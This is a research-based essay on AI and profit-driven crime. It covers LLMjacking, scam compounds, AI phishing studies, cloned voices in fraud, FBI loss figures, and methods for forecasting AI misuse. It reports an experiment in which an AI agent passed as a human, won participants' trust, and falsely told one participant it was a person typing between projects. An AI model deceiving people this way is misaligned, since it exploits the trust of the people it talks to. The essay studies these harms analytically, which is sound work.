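The trade's growth depends partly on how quickly victims cut off access. The owner of a hijacked PC might never connect a slow machine with a slightly higher electricity bill, while a company that receives a $100,000 bill will cancel the stolen credentials. A careful thief would take a little from each of many accounts, but would then have to find and test more of them. Willison wants AI companies to let customers set a spending cap that stops their service when they reach it. A cap of $1,000 a month would limit the thief to the third column of the table, however many buyers he had.

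Falling prices could hurt LLMjackers as the fall in Monero's price hurt Coinhive. If the official price of a model drops by 90%, so does the value of stolen access to it. Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, give price-conscious customers another reason not to buy from criminals. But unlike coin miners, LLMjackers get something new and expensive to sell whenever a company releases a better model. Their most dependable customers may be people the official sellers turn away, such as developers in China and people who want the images that Storm-2139 sold, since lower official prices don't help them.

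## Confidence fraud, from bulk email to cloned voices

In a confidence fraud, the criminal wins the victim's trust and the victim hands over the money himself, so AI that writes and speaks persuasively should matter far more here than in billing fraud or cryptojacking. For more than a century, new technology made it cheaper to reach victims, study them or collect their money, but a person still had to keep up the conversation.

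### From letters to scam compounds

By the late 19th century, people in Britain and the United States were getting letters about a rich man in a Spanish prison. A reader who paid to help free him would supposedly receive part of a hidden fortune. This is advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays now for a larger reward that never comes. The fraudster had to find addresses, write the letters and pay the postage before anyone replied.

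In the 1980s, fraudsters in Nigeria began sending letters and faxes that offered a share of money an official supposedly needed to move abroad. People call these 419 scams, after an article of the Nigerian Criminal Code. Email later cut the cost of contacting each target to almost nothing. But everyone who answered still needed personal replies, forged documents and a fresh excuse for each new fee, so a fraudster could correspond with only a few people at a time.

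Dating sites and social media then made it easier to find people who would welcome a message from a stranger. In romance fraud, the criminal pretends to fall in love with the victim and eventually asks for money. He could now tell from online profiles who was lonely or well off, so he wasted less time on unpromising targets. The courtship still took weeks or months of messages.

Business email fraud avoids most of that work. The criminal breaks into or imitates the email account of a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send a payment. The employee already trusts the supposed sender, so a few messages may be enough. Instead, the criminal has to study the company and needs a bank account that can take a large transfer before anyone freezes it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists losses of $3.05 billion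 from 24,768 cases of this fraud, or about $123,000 each.

The largest losses now come from long-running investment scams, which combine romance or friendship with a fake trading platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors. Workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They spend weeks befriending those who answer and then pass them to senior staff, who persuade them to invest. The platform shows invented profits and may allow a small withdrawal, so the victim sends more.

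Crime syndicates made this conversation cheaper by trafficking people into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia and forcing them to work from scripts. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and gaining their trust. The other steps had also become cheap. One survivor had heard that a copy of a trading website cost a little over $200, and cryptocurrency let victims send very large sums abroad. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of 2025 losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, or about $117,000 per complaint. To grow, a syndicate still had to traffic, house, train and guard more people, in buildings that the police could raid.

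### Why an implausible message can pay

Many 419 emails seem too crude to fool anyone. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country, although fraudsters who make up the rest of the story could easily name a different place. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the familiar story saves them work by putting off people who would reply, ask questions for weeks and never pay.

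His model compares G, the net gain from someone who pays, with C, the cost of a conversation that fails. Answering everybody is profitable only if the share of people who will pay is greater than C/(G + C). If that share is 1%, the net gain from each payer has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation.

Suppose a fraudster can send either of two emails to the same list, and each victim pays $2,000. The plausible email gets 1,000 replies, of which 10 lead to payment. The implausible one gets 100 replies, of which 6 lead to payment.

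| Email | Replies | Income | Profit at $30 a conversation | Profit at 10 cents a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 | $19,900 |
| Implausible | 100 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $11,990 |

At $30 a conversation, the implausible email is much more profitable for the scammer, because it loses four payers but avoids 900 conversations. The plausible email becomes more profitable once a conversation costs less than about $8.90.

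When conversations take up a fraudster's time, he also passes over some people who would have paid. In another of Herley's examples, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs, and the fraudster is fairly good at judging who will pay. If one person in ten would pay, he does best by pursuing about 82% of the potential payers. If only one in a hundred would, he does best by pursuing 34%, because finding the rest would take too much time spent on people who won't pay. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces actual victims by a factor of 24.

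Herley didn't compare the earnings of real emails or ask fraudsters why they wrote them as they did. Fraudsters may just copy letters that worked before, although his argument would still help to explain why the crude ones worked. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a security blog post, raises a different objection. It cites Ottenheimer's finding that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. This counts against Herley's remark that the emails select the "most gullible" people, but his model doesn't depend on that remark, because a surgeon who has savings to invest and has never heard of the scam is a good prospect.

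### If conversation costs almost nothing

If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to 10 cents, the fraudster has no reason to discourage anyone from replying. Scam emails should become more believable, and people will no longer be able to rely on crude stories as a warning sign. The fraudster can also afford to pursue smaller sums. If one reply in a hundred leads to payment, he breaks even at $3,000 per payer when a conversation costs $30, and at $10 when it costs 10 cents. He still has to collect the money, and a thousand small payments may be harder to launder than one large one.

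None of the compound workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed described a compound that had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labour still cost less than the models. However, all 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that staff used ChatGPT every day. They used it to suggest replies to victims' messages, polish their tone, and translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. Some compounds were testing whether AI could let one worker talk to several victims at once.

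Simulating a long friendship takes far more computing than writing a single scam email. The agent that Gressel and colleagues built for an experiment reprocessed the recent conversation and summaries of earlier days for every reply, and made further model calls to decide when to start a conversation. Models of a given ability have been getting cheaper, so the cost comparison with forced labour may already have changed.

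Police raids could push syndicates towards AI even if it isn't cheaper, because software doesn't need dormitories that police can search. That would fit Lyne and MacColl's view of why criminals innovate. The timing of the change would then depend more on governments in Southeast Asia than on the quality of the models.

The syndicate would then be short of senior staff. In the Myanmar division, about 261 people did work that AI might take over, and about 39 did everything else, including management, technical work, money laundering and the final persuasion, which insiders thought too important to leave to software. If AI produced three times as many victims ready to invest, the syndicate would need more senior staff or would have to neglect some victims. It might keep only the richest, in which case average losses would rise.

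### Experiments with AI persuasion

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win someone's trust over a week. Twenty-two people completed the study, each chatting on WhatsApp with two partners they believed to be human. One was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person from a university who had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The agent sent short bursts of text with small typing errors, waited before answering and went offline at night.

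On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (roughly four) for the human. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy. One participant asked the AI partner whether it was an AI and believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites this result as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust. But the human partners weren't scammers, and Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers would do better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Participants had agreed to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, so the result doesn't show whether they would have answered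 a stranger. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which may be the most useful finding. They described it as attentive and always interested. A human partner needs time to be both, and a worker handling dozens of victims has even less time for each one. The AI may have done better largely because it needed so little time to be attentive, and a criminal using AI would gain the same advantage.

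Other experiments measure a much shorter encounter, whether someone clicks a link in an email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported the click rates given earlier, 12% for generic scam emails and 54% for emails by experts or AI. Its 101 participants, recruited mostly around universities, expected to receive targeted marketing. In a fourth group, a person checked the AI's work before sending, and 56% clicked. Each group had about 25 people, so these rates represent three clicks on the generic emails and 13 or 14 in each of the other groups. The study shows a large effect of personalization, but its sample is far too small to rank AI against human experts.

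The difference in cost is clearer. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimated that, after deducting labor at a Russian wage, fully automated phishing could earn about $95 an hour, while emails by human experts would lose $2 an hour. They assumed that 2.35% of people who clicked would each lose $136. They took the 2.35% from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figure for fraud.

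Their estimate leaves out any work after the click. On their assumptions, each AI email earns about $1.58. If a person on the same Russian wage had to spend half an hour on everyone who clicked, that would cost about $1.47 per email sent and take nearly all of the profit. Herley's problem now arises with people who click instead of people who reply. A cheaper first message does little to solve it, but an AI that could also handle the half hour after the click would.

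In a 2026 user study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compared AI-written emails with real phishing emails from an industry collection. Participants rated the AI emails as more realistic and less suspicious, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. The people who saw the AI emails had scored slightly lower on a test of phishing knowledge (0.51 against 0.58), which may explain a little of the difference. The ratings also don't measure whether participants would have clicked.

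Defenders can use the same models. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block real mail. Scams that build a long friendship first are harder to catch. Gressel and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, on 250 invented conversations for each of several scams. It flagged 98% of the tax scams but correctly identified none of the early romance scam conversations, which consist of friendly chat. Both teams used models from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, for both attackers and defenders.

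### Borrowed faces and voices

Cloned voices and faces help a criminal impersonate someone the victim trusts. In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary because he thought he recognized his German boss's voice on the phone. He became suspicious and refused when the caller rang again to ask for more money. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, blamed AI voice software, but the public evidence for that is largely the insurer's own account.

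The best-known case since then is better documented. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam until a video call seemed to show the CFO and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake, and the criminals had prepared the images in advance from public recordings.

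The criminals had prepared the video in advance, so they could give instructions but couldn't hold a real conversation. Instructions were enough because the employee already knew and obeyed the people on the screen. The call removed one person's doubts about an ordinary business email fraud, and the payments went through bank accounts as usual.

Most business email fraud succeeds without AI. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about it to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, and losses in those cases totaled $30 million. Arup lost almost as much in a single case involving fake video. Fake video is probably worth the trouble mainly when one employee can approve a very large payment. A forecaster who started from the Arup case would expect far larger losses than victims reported.

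Families are a much smaller source of income. The FBI reports AI-related losses of a little over $5 million in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. The criminal needs a recording of the relative and must know whom to call, and the family can often expose the fraud by calling the relative back. Fraudsters were making these calls long before voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent may be fooled by an imperfect imitation.

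A victim who has been writing to an attractive stranger for weeks will eventually ask to see her. Workers in the compounds once had to find a real person to stand in, but face-swapping software now lets them play the part themselves. At least three-quarters of the insiders interviewed about AI described using altered faces or voices, typically for brief video calls that seem to prove the stranger is genuine.

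### What victims told the FBI

In 2025, the FBI's complaint centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion lost. Investment fraud accounted for most of the money.

| Type of fraud | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
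| Business email | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints, including other types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's breakdown by type of crime is incomplete. Its categories add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, leaving $95 million unexplained. Even if all of that were investment fraud, the share there would rise only to 8.4%.

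An article on the security news site SecureWorld (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". There is good reason to think so, since victims seldom know how a criminal wrote his messages, and the FBI thinks many don't realize AI was involved. If every compound uses ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders described, AI was involved in most of the $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud. Even half of that would be more than five times the $632 million in the table.

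The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. A victim who put money into a fake AI trading program would qualify, even if a person had written every message. So would someone who wrongly blamed AI for a convincing human voice. Investment fraud may have the highest AI-related share partly because fraudsters often offer fake investments in AI.

Correcting both errors still wouldn't show how much fraud happened because of AI. A worker who uses ChatGPT to fix his grammar might have defrauded the same victim without it. Fraud involving AI could therefore total several times more than $893 million, even though less than that amount could have depended on AI.

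Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose 48% in 2025 while losses rose only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. This fits the idea that conversation is getting cheaper, since Herley's argument implies that fraudsters who spend less on each conversation can afford to pursue people with less money. But syndicates may instead have hired or trafficked more people, and victims with smaller losses may have become more willing to report them.

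The complaint centre published no count of AI-related complaints before 2025, so its figures can't yet show a trend. The 2026 total will reflect both how much more criminals used AI and how many more victims had learned to suspect it.

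## Building a forecast from the four histories

Billing fraud, extortion, stolen computing and confidence fraud have produced dozens of schemes, and a forecaster who picks freely among them can support almost any prediction about AI. If she writes down her procedure in advance, other people can see which of her choices affected the answer, though her forecast may still be wrong.

### The procedure

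The forecaster starts by deciding what counts as one case. One scheme on one technology is a workable unit, so modem dialers are one case and ransomware is another. If she counted every gang separately, there would be hundreds of extortion cases and only a handful of billing fraud cases, and her base rate would mostly describe extortion.

For each case, the forecaster records which of the four steps criminals could already carry out when the scheme first appeared. She should rely on what people knew at the time. In hindsight, Joseph Popp's 1989 floppy-disk scheme clearly lacked a good payment channel, but an observer back then might have blamed its failure on weak encryption or the cost of posting 20,000 disks.

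She then chooses the comparison set before looking at how the cases turned out. She can apply a rule like "schemes that carried an old way of making money to a new digital technology" without knowing the outcomes, whereas "schemes that became a serious problem" excludes failures by definition.

Finally, she forecasts order, lag and scale separately, because a scheme can score high on one and low on another. Browser mining spread quickly, reaching more than 30,000 websites within about three months, but it earned most of them almost nothing.

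The table applies this to five cases, at least one from each lineage. "Routine profit" means criminals earned money from the scheme repeatedly over many months.

| Scheme | First known case | What criminals lacked | Routine profit | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modem dialers (billing fraud) | 1996 | Software to redial the modem | By 2000 | Licensing from 2004 |
| Ransomware (extortion) | 1989 | A payment channel most victims could use | From 2013 | Victims' doubts about criminals' promises |
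| Browser mining (stolen computing) | 2017 | Code to mine inside a web page | Not for most sites | The falling price of Monero |
| LLMjacking (stolen computing) | 2024 | Paid AI models worth stealing | By January 2026 | Number of buyers and cheap alternatives |
| Cloned-voice fraud (confidence fraud) | 2019 | A convincing copy of a known voice | Unclear | Bank checks and victims who call back |

Several of these entries are judgements. The Moldova dialers took money within weeks, but a court froze the operators' assets almost immediately, so the date of 2000 is based on the Madagascar phone numbers, for which AT&T billed $29 million in seven months. British complaints peaked in 2004, and regulators had curbed the scheme by the end of 2005. If screen lockers count as ransomware, routine profit began around 2010 instead of 2013.

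LLMjacking is the hardest case to put a date on. Sysdig named it in May 2024, and *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that requests to AI models through hijacked accounts rose tenfold that July. The rise shows demand for stolen access, but not that anyone was paying for it. The table uses the date when Cohen and Fogel described an open marketplace, which gives a lag of 20 months. Counting sales by the defendants in Microsoft's Storm-2139 case would shorten the lag to about two months. Nobody has published the income of either operation, so "routine profit" here is inferred from the shops staying open.

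Criminals have used cloned voices since at least 2019, but the FBI's figures on this cover only 2025, and one year isn't enough to show whether the criminals earn a steady income.

### Cheaper inputs before new payment channels

An input is anything a criminal uses to reach victims or take something from them, such as software, labour or stolen passwords. The histories suggest an ordering rule: **a scheme that needs only a cheaper input will become profitable before one that also needs a new payment channel.**

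The rule follows from the formula for a campaign's profit. A cheaper input immediately helps a criminal who can already collect payment, but even free labour earns nothing for one who can't.

Criminals can also fix a lack of software much faster than the lack of a payment channel. They can write the software or hire a programmer, but they usually have to wait for a legitimate business to build a payment channel and for the public to start using it. Extortionists, for example, could not have put prepaid vouchers in corner shops across Europe themselves.

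Three schemes in the table reached routine profit. LLMjacking took less than two years and dialers about three, and both used existing payment channels. Ransomware, which had no such channel, took 24 years. This fits the rule but supports it only weakly, partly because the history of ransomware suggested the rule. Also, even if payment channels made no difference, ransomware would have had a one-in-three chance of being the slowest.

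A comparison within extortion is more persuasive. GPCode had unbreakable encryption by 2008 but no convenient way for home users to pay, and it stayed small. The Russian screen lockers of about 2010 were much cruder, but they earned far more because victims could pay by text message.

A forecaster should apply the rule only when the input that became cheaper was the one limiting the scheme. For cloned-voice fraud, criminals needed only a cheaper input, and the bank accounts they use to receive payments already existed. Yet seven years after the first known case, most business email fraud still seems to succeed without a fake voice, probably because the lack of one wasn't holding most of these frauds back.

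The rule also doesn't predict whether a scheme will last. Browser mining needed only a piece of code and started almost immediately, but it collapsed within 18 months because each visitor brought in so little money.

### What four cases can support

A forecaster may want the probability that a new scheme will ever reach routine profit. Excluding cloned voices, whose outcome is unclear, the table has three successes in four cases, a simple base rate of 75%. But simple base rates are unreliable in small samples. Two successes in two cases, for example, would give a forecast of 100%.

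In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction:

**probability of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)**

The formula treats the forecaster as if she had seen one success and one failure before she began. Three successes in four cases give (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. Two successes in two cases give 75% instead of 100%.

The 67% is much less precise than it looks. Laplace's formula assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster thought every possible success rate equally likely. On that assumption, four cases leave a 90% chance that the true rate is between 34% and 92%, so the evidence fits both a scheme that usually fails and one that almost always succeeds. With 30 successes in 40 cases, the range would narrow to between 62% and 84%.

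The wording of the question matters almost as much. If the forecaster asks whether a scheme will reach routine profit within five years of its first known case, ransomware counts as a failure, which leaves two successes in four cases, or 50%.

Laplace's formula can't correct for forgotten failures. If the forecaster had overlooked one failure for each of her four cases, the record would be three successes in eight, and the formula would give 40%. That is close to the one in three new extortion groups that GuidePoint Security expects to reach its top tier. GuidePoint's figure is for groups rather than schemes, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable, but they are a reason to think that 67% is too high.

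The formula also assumes the cases are independent, but criminal schemes share people, tools and customers. LLMjacking, for example, grew out of the theft of cloud credentials. Four related cases provide less information than four unrelated ones, so the real uncertainty range is wider than 34% to 92%.

These connections can also improve a forecast. A new scheme that would use the same stolen credentials and the same buyers as one that already makes money should be more likely to succeed than the average scheme. A forecaster can reasonably raise her estimate, provided she says by how much.

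### The choice of class decides the answer

Philosophers call the forecaster's difficulty in choosing what to compare the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can change depending on which one we use. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem, usually associated with defining probability as a frequency, also affect the main rival theories, including those that treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Calling a forecast a personal judgement therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

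At the end of 2022, a forecaster might have wondered whether criminals would make steady money by stealing access to AI models. She might have classed this as theft of a service that companies sell by the unit and bill for later, along with modem dialers, international revenue-share fraud and mining on hacked cloud accounts. She could fairly have counted all three as successes, and Laplace's formula would then have given a probability of 80%.

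She might instead see it as a way of making money from stolen processing power. The class would then contain Bitcoin mining on home computers, Monero mining on home computers and browser mining. Only Monero mining on home computers lasted, and one success in three gives 40%.

Both classes are reasonable, and one answer is twice the other. A formal statistical criterion can help choose between classes, but three cases in each is too little data for one to work here. A University of Kent blog post discusses such a criterion, which Cheng proposed in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2009. It rewards fit to the data and penalizes added complexity, so two people with the same data would at least choose the same class.

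*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem, because statistical tools can then reduce the errors efficiently, but that the same tools can't settle the right class for a single event. A bank that scores a million payments for fraud can check whether about 40% of the payments it rated at 40% turned out to be fraudulent, and can repeat the check for payments that are large, foreign or from new customers. A person forecasting one new kind of crime has no such set of outcomes to check the forecast against.

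She can still compare the reasons behind the past outcomes. Home computers stopped earning Bitcoin because specialized chips did the same work far more cheaply. In 2022, ordinary people had no similarly cheap substitute for the best language models, which is a reason to favour the class that gives 80%. But cheaper models or free access could appear, so she shouldn't ignore the other class. Reporting both numbers and this reason would be more useful to a reader than reporting the average of the two numbers.

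### How large a scheme can grow

Success rates don't help much with scale, since a few Monero campaigns made millions of dollars and most made very little. It is easier to estimate the most that a scheme could earn:

**ceiling = victims reached per month × income per victim × months until someone blocks the payment channel**

For example, the screen-locking gang whose records Symantec found reached 5,700 computers in a day and took an average of almost $6 from each. At that rate, it would collect about $1 million in a month and $12.3 million in a year.

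The last term, the life of the payment channel, varies widely. American authorities stopped the Moldova dialers within about two months of AT&T's first alarm. AT&T ended its Madagascar contract after about seven months. Extortionists have used Bitcoin for ransomware since 2013, and nobody has closed that channel to them. If the screen-locking gang had kept up the same daily income, it would have made about $2 million in two months and about $159 million in 13 years, so the life of the payment channel alone changes the ceiling almost eightyfold.

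Saturation will normally keep actual income well below the ceiling, so the calculation is mainly useful for ruling out large claims. If someone predicts that a scheme will earn billions, the forecaster can ask how many victims it would need at a realistic income per victim, and which payment channel would carry the money for long enough.

The revenue of a scheme that sells stolen goods can depend more on the number of buyers than on the number of victims. Suppose legitimate customers spend $100 million a year on an AI service. If customers responsible for a tenth of that spending switched to stolen access at half price, the thieves would collect $5 million a year, no matter how large the victims' bills were. Stolen access may also attract people the official sellers refuse to serve, which would raise the thieves' potential revenue.

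### A forecast from the end of 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A month later, a forecaster could have applied the same procedure to AI misuse, but she would have had to leave LLMjacking out of the table because it had not yet appeared. Of the three remaining cases, dialers and ransomware succeeded and browser mining failed. Laplace's formula then gives 60%, with a 90% range of 25% to 90%. If success requires routine profit within five years, only dialers qualify, and the estimate drops to 40%.

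For the order, she would list possible schemes and write down what each one still lacked.

| Possible scheme | What was missing at the end of 2022 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters use chatbots to write and translate messages | Almost nothing | First, within about a year |
| Criminals use cloned voices and faces in payment fraud | Cheaper and more convincing copies | Early |
| Thieves steal and resell paid access to AI models | More company accounts worth stealing, and buyers | Early |
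| AI carries out most of an extortion or a long confidence fraud | Much more capable AI | Later |
| Criminals profit from AI agents that can spend their owners' money | Agents that many people trust to make payments | Last |

The ordering rule determines less of the table's order than it appears to. It only puts the last row after the others, because that scheme depends on a payment channel that companies had not yet built. The other four schemes needed only better or cheaper inputs. To rank them, the forecaster has to judge how close each input was, which in 2022 meant guessing how quickly AI would improve. An error in that guess could easily put these four in the wrong order, and the criminal histories contain nothing that would correct it.

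The histories are more helpful for estimating the lag between the first case and a regular trade. Dialers took about three years to go from their first case to routine profit, and browser mining spread within months. From those two cases, the forecaster might expect the theft of AI access to become a regular trade within about three years of the first incident, if it became one at all. She would put the probability that it ever does at 60%, and the probability that it does within five years at 40%, then lower both because her reference class leaves out so many failures.

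Her forecast of scale would depend on the payment channel. Chatbots would not widen the channels that fraudsters already used, so she should expect attempts to grow faster than losses. She would expect the trade in stolen AI access to start small, because few companies were paying much for AI in 2022, and then to grow roughly in line with legitimate sales.

She should also define "first case" and "routine profit" so that the forecast can be checked. For example, court records of repeated sales should count as routine profit, but a security company's report of an attempted theft should not.

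### Measuring AI's effect on existing crime

The top row of that forecast shows a more basic difficulty with counting only new schemes. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to fix his grammar is running the same scheme as before. Modems and web browsers each made particular schemes possible, while AI can make labour cheaper in nearly all schemes. A count of new schemes would miss this effect, although it could involve more money than all the new schemes combined.

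The alternative is to start with the amount of existing crime and estimate how much AI changes it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each kind, they multiplied four quantities:

**yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

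They first estimated a baseline, the harm with little or no help from AI. They then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI. The difference between the two totals is the uplift, or the harm that AI adds.

Because the four quantities multiply, small increases in each can produce a large increase in total damage. If 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $10,000 of damage per success, the total is $1 million a year. If AI raised each quantity by 20%, the total would reach about $2.07 million.

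Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study on ransomware against small companies, in which nine cybersecurity experts made private estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. Each expert made 50 estimates for that one kind of attack. To cover the other attacks, the team also had a language model play five imaginary experts and used its answers as the uplift estimates. The team linked the estimates to AI's scores on two tests, one made of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws.

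In the model, AI available in 2025 increased the harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack, with the largest relative increase for amateur phishing. None of the four quantities consistently drove the increase. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts.

There are good reasons for that caution. In the one case where the team could compare them, human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. In the model, AI also reduced the harm from espionage and from ransomware against large companies, but part of that reduction was probably an artefact. The simulated experts often gave a narrower range than the baseline had, which removed some of the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average. The finding about phishing is also uncertain, because neither test measures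 how well AI can persuade people.

Compared with the criminal histories, the model's main omission is the payment channel. Its attack steps end with the damage to the victim, with no separate step for collecting the money, although the ransomware versions include the size of the payment. If AI doubled the number of successful intrusions while victims became half as willing to pay, the criminals' income wouldn't change, but the model could still show a large increase in harm. That result may be right for estimating damage, but it is a poor guide to whether more criminals will take up the scheme.

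The baseline is also getting harder to measure. Murray and colleagues could use data from two or three years earlier, before most criminals had AI. Anyone who repeats the exercise now will find that recent crime figures already include AI's effects. Failures are still missing from the record, because attackers reveal little about their work and mostly reveal successes.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could add, and compares it with a legal threshold of $1 billion. It treats extra attacks as a fraction of the existing number and gives them their own success rate. This matters because AI may attract unskilled people to difficult targets, where most of them will fail. Suppose skilled attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time. If AI brings in 200 more attempts with a 1% success rate,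 the number of successes rises from 50 to 52. At the same 5% rate, the newcomers would have added ten successes instead of two.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on the best available method for such calculations. They point out that engineers can estimate the risk from a nuclear reactor because they can list the ways it might fail, but nobody can write a complete list for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings. Crime for profit is somewhat easier to bound, because even an unexpected use of AI has to get through the same four steps.

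### Combining history with a survey

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used past attacks and a survey to estimate how much more damage worms that destroy or lock data might do if AI made them easier to build. They did this work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

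Halstead and Righetti looked for the missing step in the history, as one can with ransomware. Between 1999 and 2005, individual hackers repeatedly released worms that infected huge numbers of machines. Such attacks became rare as companies improved their security. Then, in April 2017, a group leaked powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within about two months, other attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. They concluded that the main obstacle was the skill to write such tools, which they call elite exploits and which can take control of more than 10 million computers without the owners doing anything.

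Halstead and Righetti list 17 past worm attacks, only four of which damaged data. Some of the original damage figures, such as $65 billion for a worm called SoBig, are implausibly large, and Halstead and Righetti don't trust them. They use the list mainly to show how often attacks happened and who was willing to launch them.

For a base rate, they count two worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion of damage, and put the chance of such an attack at about 13% a year. But both came in 2017 and depended on the same leak, so they are hardly independent. If we instead count years with at least one such attack, we get one in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, or 6%. Laplace's formula raises that to 11%. The three figures are close enough for a rough forecast, but all assume that attackers' abilities stay about the same, which AI might change.

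To estimate that change, they multiplied the chance that a type of attacker could launch a worm by the chance that someone of that type would want to. They combined the results for five types of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states, and multiplied by the likely damage. For instance, if two types each had a 50% chance of being able to attack and a 40% chance of wanting to, each would have a 20% chance of attacking. The chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If the likely damage were $10 billion, the expected loss would be $3.6 billion.

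In mid-2025, they also surveyed 13 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, and eight experts in cybersecurity or AI. They asked them to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit in three months, and that anyone could download the AI without safeguards. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the chance without the AI advance. The median superforecaster gave 15%, about three times the chance without it.

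The groups therefore agreed much more about the effect of AI than about the underlying risk, which is a good reason to estimate the two separately. With so few respondents, however, one or two could have moved the expert median. Respondents also estimated that total yearly damage without better AI would be about $10 billion to $15 billion, roughly ten times what the historical record implies. Halstead and Righetti considered those estimates implausible and gave them less weight.

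The survey did worse on timing, since past worms could help respondents identify the obstacle but not predict how soon AI would remove it. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster about two years sooner. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. An earlier Claude model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts when given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Claude Mythos produced 181 from the same flaws.

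The worm study also covers attackers whom a forecast based on criminal profits would miss. Only about a quarter of the 17 attacks clearly aimed to make money. Others seem to have been meant to cause destruction or prove their creators' skill, and NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine. An attacker who doesn't want to be paid doesn't need a payment channel, so the ordering rule gives no reason to expect a delay once they have the tools.

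## Which AI misuse came first, and how large it grew

The forecast from the end of 2022 was that chatbot-written messages would come first and theft through AI agents that spend money would come last. Most reports of AI crime describe one case or one kind of offence, so they can't confirm that order. Criminal forums are more useful because their members discuss many schemes in the same place.

### What forum members used AI for

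Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas examined these discussions for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using a Cambridge University database of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They searched for words like "GPT" and "Claude" and dropped threads that began before November 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025. They used software to sort the threads into topics and read 3,203 of them closely. They later added a sample that ran to July 10, 2026.

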